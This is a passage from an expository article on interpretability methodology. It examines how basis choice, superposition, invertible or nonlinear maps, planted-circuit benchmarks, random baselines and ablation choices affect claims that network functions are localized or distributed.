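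Analysts can guard against rescaling by measuring the effects of ablation instead of the size of weights. They can guard against splitting by merging neurons whose activations are always proportional, but real duplicates are only roughly alike, so analysts have to choose a similarity threshold. Rotation is harder to handle because a layer has infinitely many possible sets of axes.

### Ten neurons or one layer

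Even if the network stays the same, the analyst also has to choose how large the components are. Suppose a network has 12 layers of 100 neurons, and a function depends equally on ten neurons in the fifth layer. The function's participation ratio is 10 if the components are neurons and 1 if they are layers. If the ten neurons were in ten different layers, the ratio would be 10 either way.

If we count components, the function is more spread out across neurons than across layers, since it involves ten neurons and one layer. Dividing by the total number of each reverses the comparison, because ten neurons are 0.8 percent of the network's neurons and one layer is 8 percent of its layers.

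Ablation scores for small components don't add up to the score for the larger component that contains them. For example, ten partly redundant neurons can each score 0 while their layer scores 1. Engineers should measure the components they can delete or edit, whether those are whole layers or single neurons.

### When are neurons special?

The 45-degree rotation left the outputs unchanged only because the units had no activation function. If both units are ReLU neurons and receive x_A = 1 and x_B = −1, they output 1 and 0. If we rotate the inputs first, the neurons receive √2 and 0 and output the same values, which become 1 and −1 when we rotate them back. The rotation has changed what the network computes, so the neuron axes are not interchangeable with other axes.

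Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the network makes features more likely to line up with those axes than with others. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares activation functions to a processor whose operations act on whole bytes. Programs for such a processor are more likely to keep related information together in a byte than to scatter it over memory. Similarly, a network is more likely to give a feature its own neuron if its activation function acts on each neuron separately. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

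A transformer's residual stream has no activation function of its own. Components read from it and write to it through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, shows that a common type of transformer computes the same function if every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by a rotation and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation. The rotation has to be the same throughout the model, from the input vectors to the final readout. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model with 200 million parameters. Random rotations changed its prediction error much less than retraining it from a different random starting point did.

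In a typical layer, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, although the argument above suggests that individual coordinates should mean nothing in particular. If features lay along random directions, the extreme values would be spread over many coordinates. They tested this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

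They suspected the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) found that a 12-million-parameter model did not develop a privileged basis when trained with a simpler optimizer. The axes along which a model's features line up may therefore be partly a side effect of how it was trained, as the spread of Sager and colleagues' arithmetic networks was.

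In the models that researchers have compared, a model's own coordinates match another model's only slightly better than randomly rotated coordinates do. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, then tested the matches on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own coordinates matched better than randomly rotated ones in all twelve pairs of models, but much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find. This is compatible with *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which reports that the residual streams of separately trained transformers differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation.

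An index of spread over the stream's coordinates therefore depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of axes. An index over the neurons in MLP blocks is better justified, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

### More features than neurons

Even neurons with a privileged role may be too few for all the features a network uses. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can hold three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, reading the layer along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. The arrangement works well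 as long as the features are rarely active together.

No rotation can give three features an axis each in a two-dimensional layer. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by describing the layer with more units than it has neurons. In a common form, it converts the layer's activation vector h into a longer list f and then tries to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b)

ĥ = W_d f

Training adjusts W_e, W_d and b to make ĥ close to h, while a penalty on the sum of f's entries keeps most of them at zero. With three units, the autoencoder could learn the three directions in the example. The second feature, which has a participation ratio of 1.9 over the neurons, would then have a ratio of 1 over the autoencoder's units, so a feature spread over the layer would be represented by a single component.

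But the penalty favors descriptions with few active units, so the concentration is partly a result of the method's design. The analyst also chooses how many units the autoencoder has. A small autoencoder might have one unit for dogs and a larger one might have a unit for each breed, so the same computation could seem to use one component or dozens.

There is some evidence that learned directions are better units of analysis than neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* compared 80 neurons in an image classifier with directions that a related method had found from the same neurons' activity. 560 participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a direction and chose which of two other images belonged with them. They did better with the learned directions, especially in the deepest layers. Ablating the directions also reduced the classifier's scores more than ablating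 neurons did, but this result is less persuasive because a direction that combines many neurons can easily carry more of a layer's activity than one neuron.

This study calls the learned directions "distributed" because each covers many neurons, although each is a single unit in the new description. Olah instead calls a word's vector distributed because independent aspects of the word, such as singular or plural, male or female, and large or small, have different directions. He says that one could rotate the representation to give each aspect its own axis. A rotation can't change whether a representation is distributed under his definition, but it can under any definition that counts neurons.

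### Modules that no neuron belongs to

If rotation can hide two separate functions, an analyst can also try to undo it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for a matrix Q that turns a layer's activation vector h into z = Qh. They divided z into a block of coordinates for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. The search used three families of maps, each of which includes the one before:

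- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- An orthogonal map can also rotate the axes, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to those in the other blocks.
- An invertible map can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit, so the directions no longer have to be at right angles.

Skewing the axes can separate signals that a rotation can't. Suppose a network writes A's signal along (1, 0) and B's along (1, 1), so that its two neurons hold x_A + x_B and x_B. A rotation keeps the 45-degree angle between the two directions, so it can't put them on separate axes. Subtracting the second neuron's value from the first, which is a skew, isolates x_A.

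Saha and colleagues tested the blocks by ablation in small recurrent networks with 256 hidden neurons. At every time step, they computed z, set one block to zero, converted the result back into neuron activations and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max( min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation should impair, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the other task. In one experiment, ten networks had to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on motion and 3.6 on color. Removing the color block lowered it by 31.4 points on color and 2.6 on motion. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

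Even if each ability were lost completely, the index would be only about 0.37, because the intact networks were right 87 percent of the time and guessing between two answers is right half the time. An index of 0.28 is therefore a strong dissociation, even though Saha and colleagues say that a perfect one approaches 1. This dissociation appeared only with invertible maps. Sets of neurons and rotated axes gave an index near zero at every block size tested.

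The main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks at once. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks had softplus neurons, which behave like a smoothed ReLU, and others had tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that tanh networks lack modules, because most of their neurons are about equally involved in different tasks. The index for this pair of tasks was as follows:

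| Way of choosing the blocks | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons whose activity varied mainly in one task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better set of neurons raised the tanh networks' score only to 0.08. These networks have essentially no separation between the two tasks when the components are neurons, but considerable separation when the components are directions. An engineer could therefore disable one task by removing directions while the network runs, but not by deleting neurons.

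Every orthogonal map is invertible, so the best invertible map must score at least as well as the best orthogonal one. But the softplus score is slightly lower for invertible maps (0.70 against 0.73), so the search doesn't always find the best map. A low score may therefore mean either that no map separates the functions or that the search missed one that does.

### Sorting images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied the method to pretrained vision and language models, this time without ablating anything. They trained the maps on pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. For images, one pair showed the same scene in two artistic styles, and another showed two scenes in the same style. The training pulled same-scene pairs together in the content block and same-style pairs together in the style block.

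They then found each image's nearest neighbors in each block, using 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's nearest neighbors in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbors in the content block did. The ratio was 7 with an orthogonal map and only 1.1 with a permutation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. The maps ranked in the same order in most other vision models, but no map produced much separation in the ResNet family.

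In language models, the two properties were grammatical structure and meaning. With an invertible map on GPT-2 XL, the closest match to a sentence shared its grammar only about 5 percent as often in the meaning block as in the grammar block. With a permutation, this happened equally often in both blocks.

These results show that a linear map can sort the information in a layer, but not that the model uses the two kinds of information separately. The recurrent networks in the motion and color experiment illustrate the difference. A standard method found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and color signals well, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues propose a suitable test for vision models: remove the content block and see whether the model gets worse at recognizing objects but not at judging textures.

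The recurrent networks therefore provide evidence about separate processing, and the vision and language models so far provide evidence only about separate representation.

### Does the training build in the separation?

Part of the separation in the vision and language experiments is built in, because the blocks cannot share coordinates and the training favors a content block that doesn't vary with style and a style block that doesn't vary with content. This gives some support to the objection that a flexible enough map will find two separate blocks in anything.

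But the method does not automatically produce the result on new images. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels, the ratios stayed close to 1. They also tried to separate the exact content of pictures of digits from which digit each picture showed. This failed, as it should, because the exact content determines the digit. Neither control shows that the vision model created the separation, since color and texture may already be easy to separate from shape in the pixels. Applying the method to an untrained network would show how much training adds.

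In the recurrent networks, the training required only that each block contain enough information for its own task. It did not reward a block for excluding information about the other task, so it did less to guarantee the separation. However, the researchers computed a rough version of the index every 100 rounds of training and kept the map that scored best, which favors maps that produce a dissociation. They measured the reported scores on new trials, which reduces this bias but may not remove it.

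They also replaced the learned maps in the motion and color networks with random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts, and the average index fell from 0.26 to about 0.001. A score near zero is unsurprising, though, because removing a random block of at most a few dozen of the 256 directions probably discards little that either task needs. Learning the maps from shuffled answers gave 0.01, and much the same objection applies.

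Pairs of tasks that overlap are a better control, because the search then used the correct answers. In one pair, the networks compared two stimuli with or without a delay between them. In the other, they made the same comparison with or without a second set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favorable settings, the index never exceeded 0.06 for either pair, in softplus or tanh networks. The method evidently doesn't separate every pair of tasks, and it failed to separate these two, as one would expect for tasks that overlap.

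Motion and color were not completely separate either. Removing the remaining directions, which belonged to neither block, lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 percentage points. The networks seem to have two fairly separate sets of directions, along with others that both tasks need.

### What if any map is allowed?

Moving from permutations to rotations to invertible maps usually raised the separation scores, and one could go further and allow maps that bend the space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show where this leads. They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The analyst proceeds as follows:

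1. Choose an algorithm with a variable in the middle, such as whether two inputs are equal.
2. Train a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and replace those coordinates in one run with their values from the other.
4. Convert the result back into activations, let the network finish, and check whether its output matches the output of the algorithm after the same swap.

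The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is high, researchers usually conclude that the network computes the variable and that the chosen coordinates represent it.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild in practice. For instance, each input must produce a different activation vector in every layer, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

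This happens because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces its own activation vector, so the map can match the vector to its input and give the variable's value without relying on the network to compute it. After the swap, the map only has to return an activation vector that makes the network produce the required output. The network therefore only has to give different inputs different activation vectors and be capable of producing the answers.

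Trained maps came close to this limit. In one test, the task was to complete sentences with the right person's name, and the algorithm's variable was the order in which the two names appeared. With a powerful nonlinear map, the match was almost perfect in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the variables seemed easy to find with linear maps in the early layers and hard to find in the last one. Nonlinear maps located them in every layer, so their apparent location depended on the type of map.

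If any reversible map is allowed, an analyst can find one for nearly any network that puts a variable in its own block of coordinates, or two variables in separate blocks. Another reversible map could mix the blocks together again. Nearly every network would then count as both localized and distributed, so the terms would no longer distinguish one from another.

A partial remedy is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed. But a map may generalize and still perform some of the computation attributed to the network, so the analyst also needs a reason to allow some maps and not others.

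The best reason for choosing linear maps is that they resemble what the network can do. A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so in one step it can read any direction but not a quantity that only a deep nonlinear map can extract. Sutter and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the success of linear maps roughly followed the language model's own ability as it learned the task. They don't claim this proves that the model represents its variables linearly, partly because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

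*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the analyst is looking for. The argument from weighted sums justifies every linear map equally, so it gives no reason to prefer neurons, rotated axes or skewed axes. In the tanh networks, the index was 0.00, 0.37 or 0.47 depending on that choice.

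## How can a measurement be checked?

Nobody knows in advance how a trained language model divides its work, so researchers who measure spread, separation or convergence usually have no answer key. They can check their methods in four ways:

- They can plant a mechanism in a network and see whether a method finds it. If it doesn't, the method is unreliable. If it does, the method works at least on networks of that kind.
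- They can apply the method to a device that engineers designed and fully understand, such as a computer chip. This shows whether the conclusions that people would draw from the results are true.
- They can repeat the measurement on a baseline where the property should be absent, such as an untrained network or a random group of components. If the score is just as high there, it is no evidence of the property.
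- They can apply several methods to one model. If the results conflict, at least one method is wrong or the methods measure different things. Agreement is weaker evidence, because methods that share a mistaken assumption can all be wrong together.

### Planting a circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns known programs into transformers, such as the tiny one that Miller and colleagues tested. But unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition.

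Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a component and trained the transformer to meet three goals:

1. It gives the right answers.
2. If the experimenters replace the value of a step with its value from another input, and do the same to the assigned component, the program and the transformer give the same output.
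3. If they do this to a component with no assigned step, the output stays correct.

The third goal keeps components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. The assigned component could compute this while two spare components add x and −x, which cancel. The network would meet the first two goals, but replacing the activation of one spare component would change the output. In the models that Gupta and colleagues trained without the third goal, components outside the circuit did affect the output.

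Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the collection's 86 models. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. ACDC, the pruning algorithm that Makou and colleagues used, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, the two scored about the same.

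The planted models had very small gradients, though, possibly because they were trained until they met the goals perfectly, and this may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The answer key also depends on the type of ablation. Only components in the circuit mattered when the experimenters replaced activations with averages, but others mattered too when they replaced activations with zeros. The models are also tiny and perform one task each. Gupta and colleagues see them as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model.

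Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested more methods on a model with a planted circuit for completing sentences with the right name. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Exact patching, which replaces the activation on each connection in turn and measures the effect, scored 0.28, meaning that it ranked a connection from the circuit below one from outside it about 72 percent of the time. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. A test on one model is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does show that measuring individual effects directly does not guarantee finding the circuit.

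### Choosing where a network learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where a network learns something instead of which algorithm it learns. For each kind of training example, they choose a region of the network and block the learning signal to the rest of the selected layers. If a layer's activation vector is a, and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

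m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the learning signal from passing back through it. The two terms add up to a, so the mask doesn't change the network's output. However, only the unmasked neurons pass the learning signal back to earlier weights.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and penalized large values to encourage the halves to specialize. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. It reproduced 5 to 9, but its output was nearly constant for 0 to 4, so the second half contained little information about those digits.

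The separate decoder matters because training on one set of digits does not by itself keep out information about the other. Cloud and colleagues found that a network trained on only one set could also reconstruct the other with little error.

They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", only the first coordinate of the residual stream received the learning signal in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output vector for "California" lined up best with this coordinate, followed by those for variants of the word and then for "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Increasing this single coordinate made the model write about California.

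Cloud and colleagues developed gradient routing to make AI models easier to control, but a model trained with it could also test localization methods. A good method should identify the first coordinate as important for California. It could also correctly identify other coordinates, because the experimenters did not stop the model from learning about California from other words.

### A chip with a known design

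In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and the simulation reproduces the state of each one. They studied three behaviors of the chip, which were starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Analysis | Result | Why it misled |
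|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, such as transistors that store information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how it computes |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games; some stopped only one | Transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding bits, and none is specific to a game |
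| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to certain levels | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
| Correlating pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations, which suggest independence | Assuming independence badly mispredicts how often many transistors switch together |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
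| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some true links, but no link from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers (both store numbers), so the method missed a real connection |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

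The removal experiment is the most relevant to localization. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, removing them produces a double dissociation. The measurements are correct, since each game does fail without its transistor, but they don't show that the chip has parts for particular games. The games use the chip's basic operations in different ways. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Tasks such as school math may be too broad for the same reason, because a language model probably combines many operations to do them.

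A chip is not a trained network, and some of these errors may be less serious in networks that learn specialized parts. But Jonas and Kording point out that the chip should be easier to analyze than a brain in many ways, because it is small and deterministic and experimenters can record or remove any part of it.

### What random networks already contain

Training is responsible for a property only if the property is weaker or absent without training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of versions of these models with random weights.

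To score the autoencoder's units, another language model described what activated each one. Given the description and some text with marked tokens, that model then judged whether the marks were on the tokens that activated the unit. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, but the smallest random models scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

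Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify patterns in text. For example, an autoencoder unit might respond only to the word "river" because that word always enters the network as the same vector. A clear description of a unit is therefore not evidence that training concentrated a computation in that unit.

Another measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In random models, most units responded to only one or a few tokens, and this did not change with depth.

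The type of random network matters too. Networks with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the untrained model did. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the untrained one might therefore credit training with effects that depend only on the size of the weights.

### Random groups and random directions

When a test removes components to see whether a model loses an ability, the usual baseline is to remove a random group of components from the same trained model. An untrained network is not a useful baseline because it doesn't have the ability in the first place. The random group should have the same number of components from each layer as the group being tested, to control for position, which may explain the results for synergistic heads.

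If the components are directions, the baseline should be random directions, but these are easy to beat, as they were in Saha and colleagues' networks. A harder test is to rotate the whole layer at random and repeat the search for the best coordinates. If the search does equally well after the rotation, the original axes have no special role.

### Do different methods agree?

The *MIB* benchmark compares methods on the same models and prompts. Its circuit track measures faithfulness for circuits containing between 0.1 and 100 percent of a model's connections. One score is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits reproduced nothing until they included the whole model would score 0.75, about the same as random circuits.

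| Method | Completing names, GPT-2 Small | Completing names, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Patching effects estimated from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Estimated from several gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Estimated from several gradients, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
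| Estimated for whole heads and MLP blocks | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The four methods that rank connections score almost equally well on GPT-2 Small but not on the other models, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. Methods with equal scores may also have selected different connections, since different circuits can be equally faithful.

Circuits made of whole heads and blocks score poorly partly because the benchmark counts all of a head's outgoing connections toward the circuit's size, even if the ability needs only one of them. The type of ablation used to estimate effects also matters. Using average activations instead of activations from a contrast prompt worsened the GPT-2 score from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark uses contrast prompts to test the circuits.

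*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares later entries. One discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of prompts. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small and 0.01 on Qwen for completing names, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where the best method scored 0.09. Another entry, which traced whole paths through the model, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.57 on Qwen for completing names.

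The benchmark's second track uses interchange intervention accuracy to test whether a method can find a particular variable in a layer's activations. In one task, the variable is a city's continent. Replacing it should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answers about the country or language. On Gemma-2, learned rotated directions averaged 75 percent across layers, compared with 66 percent for a selection of the layer's own coordinates and 64 percent for a selection of sparse autoencoder units. Replacing the whole activation vector scored 48 percent, because it also changed answers that should have stayed the same.

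Mueller and colleagues conclude that a layer's own coordinates can be useful units. But these coordinates come from the residual stream, whose axes are mostly arbitrary. Repeating the selection with randomly rotated coordinates would show whether the original ones have any advantage.

No method reliably found a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Scores were at chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly better for Llama-3.1. The models may represent the variable in a way that these methods can't detect, or they may have no such variable, which would fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that a similar Llama model does arithmetic with many narrow rules. Arad and colleagues report that another team later improved scores on this track, partly with nonlinear maps. Those gains need to be checked on random networks, given Sutter and colleagues' results with such maps.

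### Testing a circuit as a hypothesis

Comparing methods shows which circuits are better, but not whether any of them is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (40 to 60 percent) and lower on the rest.
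- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every connection matters more than connections added to the circuit at random.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. Researchers had found four other circuits in trained models. Of these, the circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the circuit for completing software documentation passed the minimality test. The circuit for completing names in GPT-2 Small and the circuit for choosing a year later than a given year failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections from the name circuit, and half from the year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

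A pass is less informative than a failure, because a circuit passes unless the data show a clear violation. Even a poor circuit could pass if it is tested on only a few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations.

They also compared the circuits with random ones, and the results were better. The name and year circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same number of connections from the rest of the model.

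However, removal tests can give strange results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a contrast prompt, removing only the name or year circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros, so one kind of removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Testing the claim "this ability is concentrated in these heads"

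Suppose a researcher claims that an ability of GPT-2 Small is concentrated in five of its 144 attention heads. One could test the claim as follows (the results are invented):

1. Choose the prompts, the score and the replacement activations in advance. Use half of the prompts to select the five heads and the other half for all later tests. If the MLP blocks stay intact throughout, the claim is only about how the ability is spread among the heads.
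2. Run the same search on a model with a planted circuit. If it misses the planted heads, its choice of heads in GPT-2 Small deserves little trust.
3. Keep the five heads and neutralize the other 139. Suppose this preserves 85 percent of the model's score. Repeat the test with 99 random groups that have the same number of heads from each layer, and suppose that none preserves more than 10 percent.
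4. Restore the other heads and remove the five. Suppose the score falls by 80 percent, compared with at most 20 percent for any of the random groups. Beating random groups isn't enough to show concentration, because the five most important heads would usually do so even if all 144 contributed. The stronger evidence is that removing 3.5 percent of the heads eliminates 80 percent of the score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with another kind of replacement, such as average activations. If removing the five heads now lowers the score by only 15 percent, most of the original effect may have come from losing a constant signal.
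6. Search for the heads again with a different method. Two random choices of five heads would have an average of 0.17 heads in common, so an overlap of four would be strong agreement.

If the five heads pass step 3 but removing them has little effect, other heads can probably do the same job. The researcher should look for these backups by repeating the search with the five removed. If the five fail step 3 but removing them destroys the ability, they are a necessary part of a larger mechanism. In either case, the ability is not concentrated in those five heads alone.

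## Can a network without module boundaries have a center?

The word "centralized" describes how the parts of a system relate to one another, so it can only apply to a system that has parts. When engineers build a device from separate modules, they know which module the others depend on. A trained network has neurons, heads and layers, but engineers chose those before training, and the functions that the network learns need not divide along the same lines. This suggests a skeptical argument:

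1. Whether a network is centralized depends on how an analyst divides it into parts.
2. Different divisions of the same network give different answers.
3. Nothing about a trained network makes one division the right one.
4. So there is no fact about whether the network is centralized.

Rotating or splitting neurons changes the scores but not the outputs, which supports the second premise. The third premise is harder to establish, and the conclusion may not follow even if all three are true.

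### Finding parts by damage

One way to look for a network's parts is to damage it and see which function it loses. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that this method assumes locality, her term for the undamaged parts continuing to work as before. If they do, the missing part must have performed whatever function the damaged system has lost.

One of her examples is patients who lose their knowledge of living things but keep most of their other knowledge. This could happen even without the separate store for living things that locality suggests. Suppose the brain has one store for how things look and another for what they do, that each store helps to activate the other, and that most of what people know about animals is visual. Damage to the visual store would remove most of a patient's knowledge of animals, and the other store might then get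 too little support to retrieve the rest.

Farah concluded that dropping the locality assumption leads to more plausible inferences about the normal brain, both in this case and in two others involving visual attention and face recognition. Locality also fails in language models, where later layers can compensate for a missing one.

However, parts can interact and still be distinct. The explanation above, for example, needs two stores, each with its own contents. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a published reply to Farah, likewise argued that giving up locality does not commit anyone to distributed representations. *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* (Goel, Nichelli and Grafman, 1997) questioned how Farah's own computer models violated the assumption. The failure of locality makes damage a poor guide to a network's boundaries, but it does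 not show that the network has none.

### Many explanations of one network

The third premise gets stronger support from Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network pick out a single explanation. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one input is true). The network is so small that they could check every possible circuit. They searched for explanations in two ways:

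- Starting from circuits, they looked for sets of neurons and connections that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They found 85. They then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates when the experimenters swapped activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

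A single neuron can compute either OR or AND, depending on the threshold above which we count its activation as "true". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might not have this problem, but say that someone would have to show why.

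These counts combine redundancy with ambiguity. If two separate circuits can each compute XOR, the network has a backup, and it can still have distinct parts. The circuits also did not have to be minimal, so some may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the result. The two interpretations of a single neuron are a more serious problem for anyone who wants one correct explanation, because both fit the same activations.

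### What a complete claim has to name

One reply to the skeptic accepts that the answer depends on the analyst's choices and asks analysts to state them. "The town is 50 kilometers away" is incomplete until someone says where the distance starts, but nobody concludes that there are no facts about distance. A complete claim about spread could take this form:

*For function F, with components K, intervention I, inputs D and tolerance t, n components are enough.*

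Claims about separation or convergence need the same five choices.

A small network that calculates electricity bills shows how much the choices matter. One hidden neuron always holds the fixed charge of 90. Nine others each hold the cost of one appliance, which is equally likely to be 2 (if the household used it) or 0 (if not). The main output adds up all ten numbers, and a second output copies the heater's neuron.

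Suppose an analyst sets one neuron at a time to zero and records the average change in the bill. The change is 90 for the fixed-charge neuron and 1 for each of the nine appliance neurons, for a total of 99. If the tolerance allows a description to leave out 10 percent of this total, the description needs to include only the fixed-charge neuron.

If the analyst replaces activations with their averages instead, the result is the opposite. The fixed-charge neuron always equals its average, so replacing it changes nothing. Each appliance neuron is always 1 above or below its average, so all nine contribute equally and the description needs every one of them. The other choices can also change the answer:

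| Function | Components | Replacement | Inputs | Tolerance | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Neurons | Zero | All households | 10% | 1 |
| Bill | Neurons | Zero | All households | 5% | 6 |
| Bill | Neurons | Average | All households | 10% | 9 |
| Bill | Neurons | Average | Households that use only the heater, or nothing | 10% | 1 |
| Bill | Fixed-charge neuron, and the appliance neurons as one block | Average | All households | 10% | 1 |
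| Heater cost | Neurons | Average | All households | 10% | 1 |

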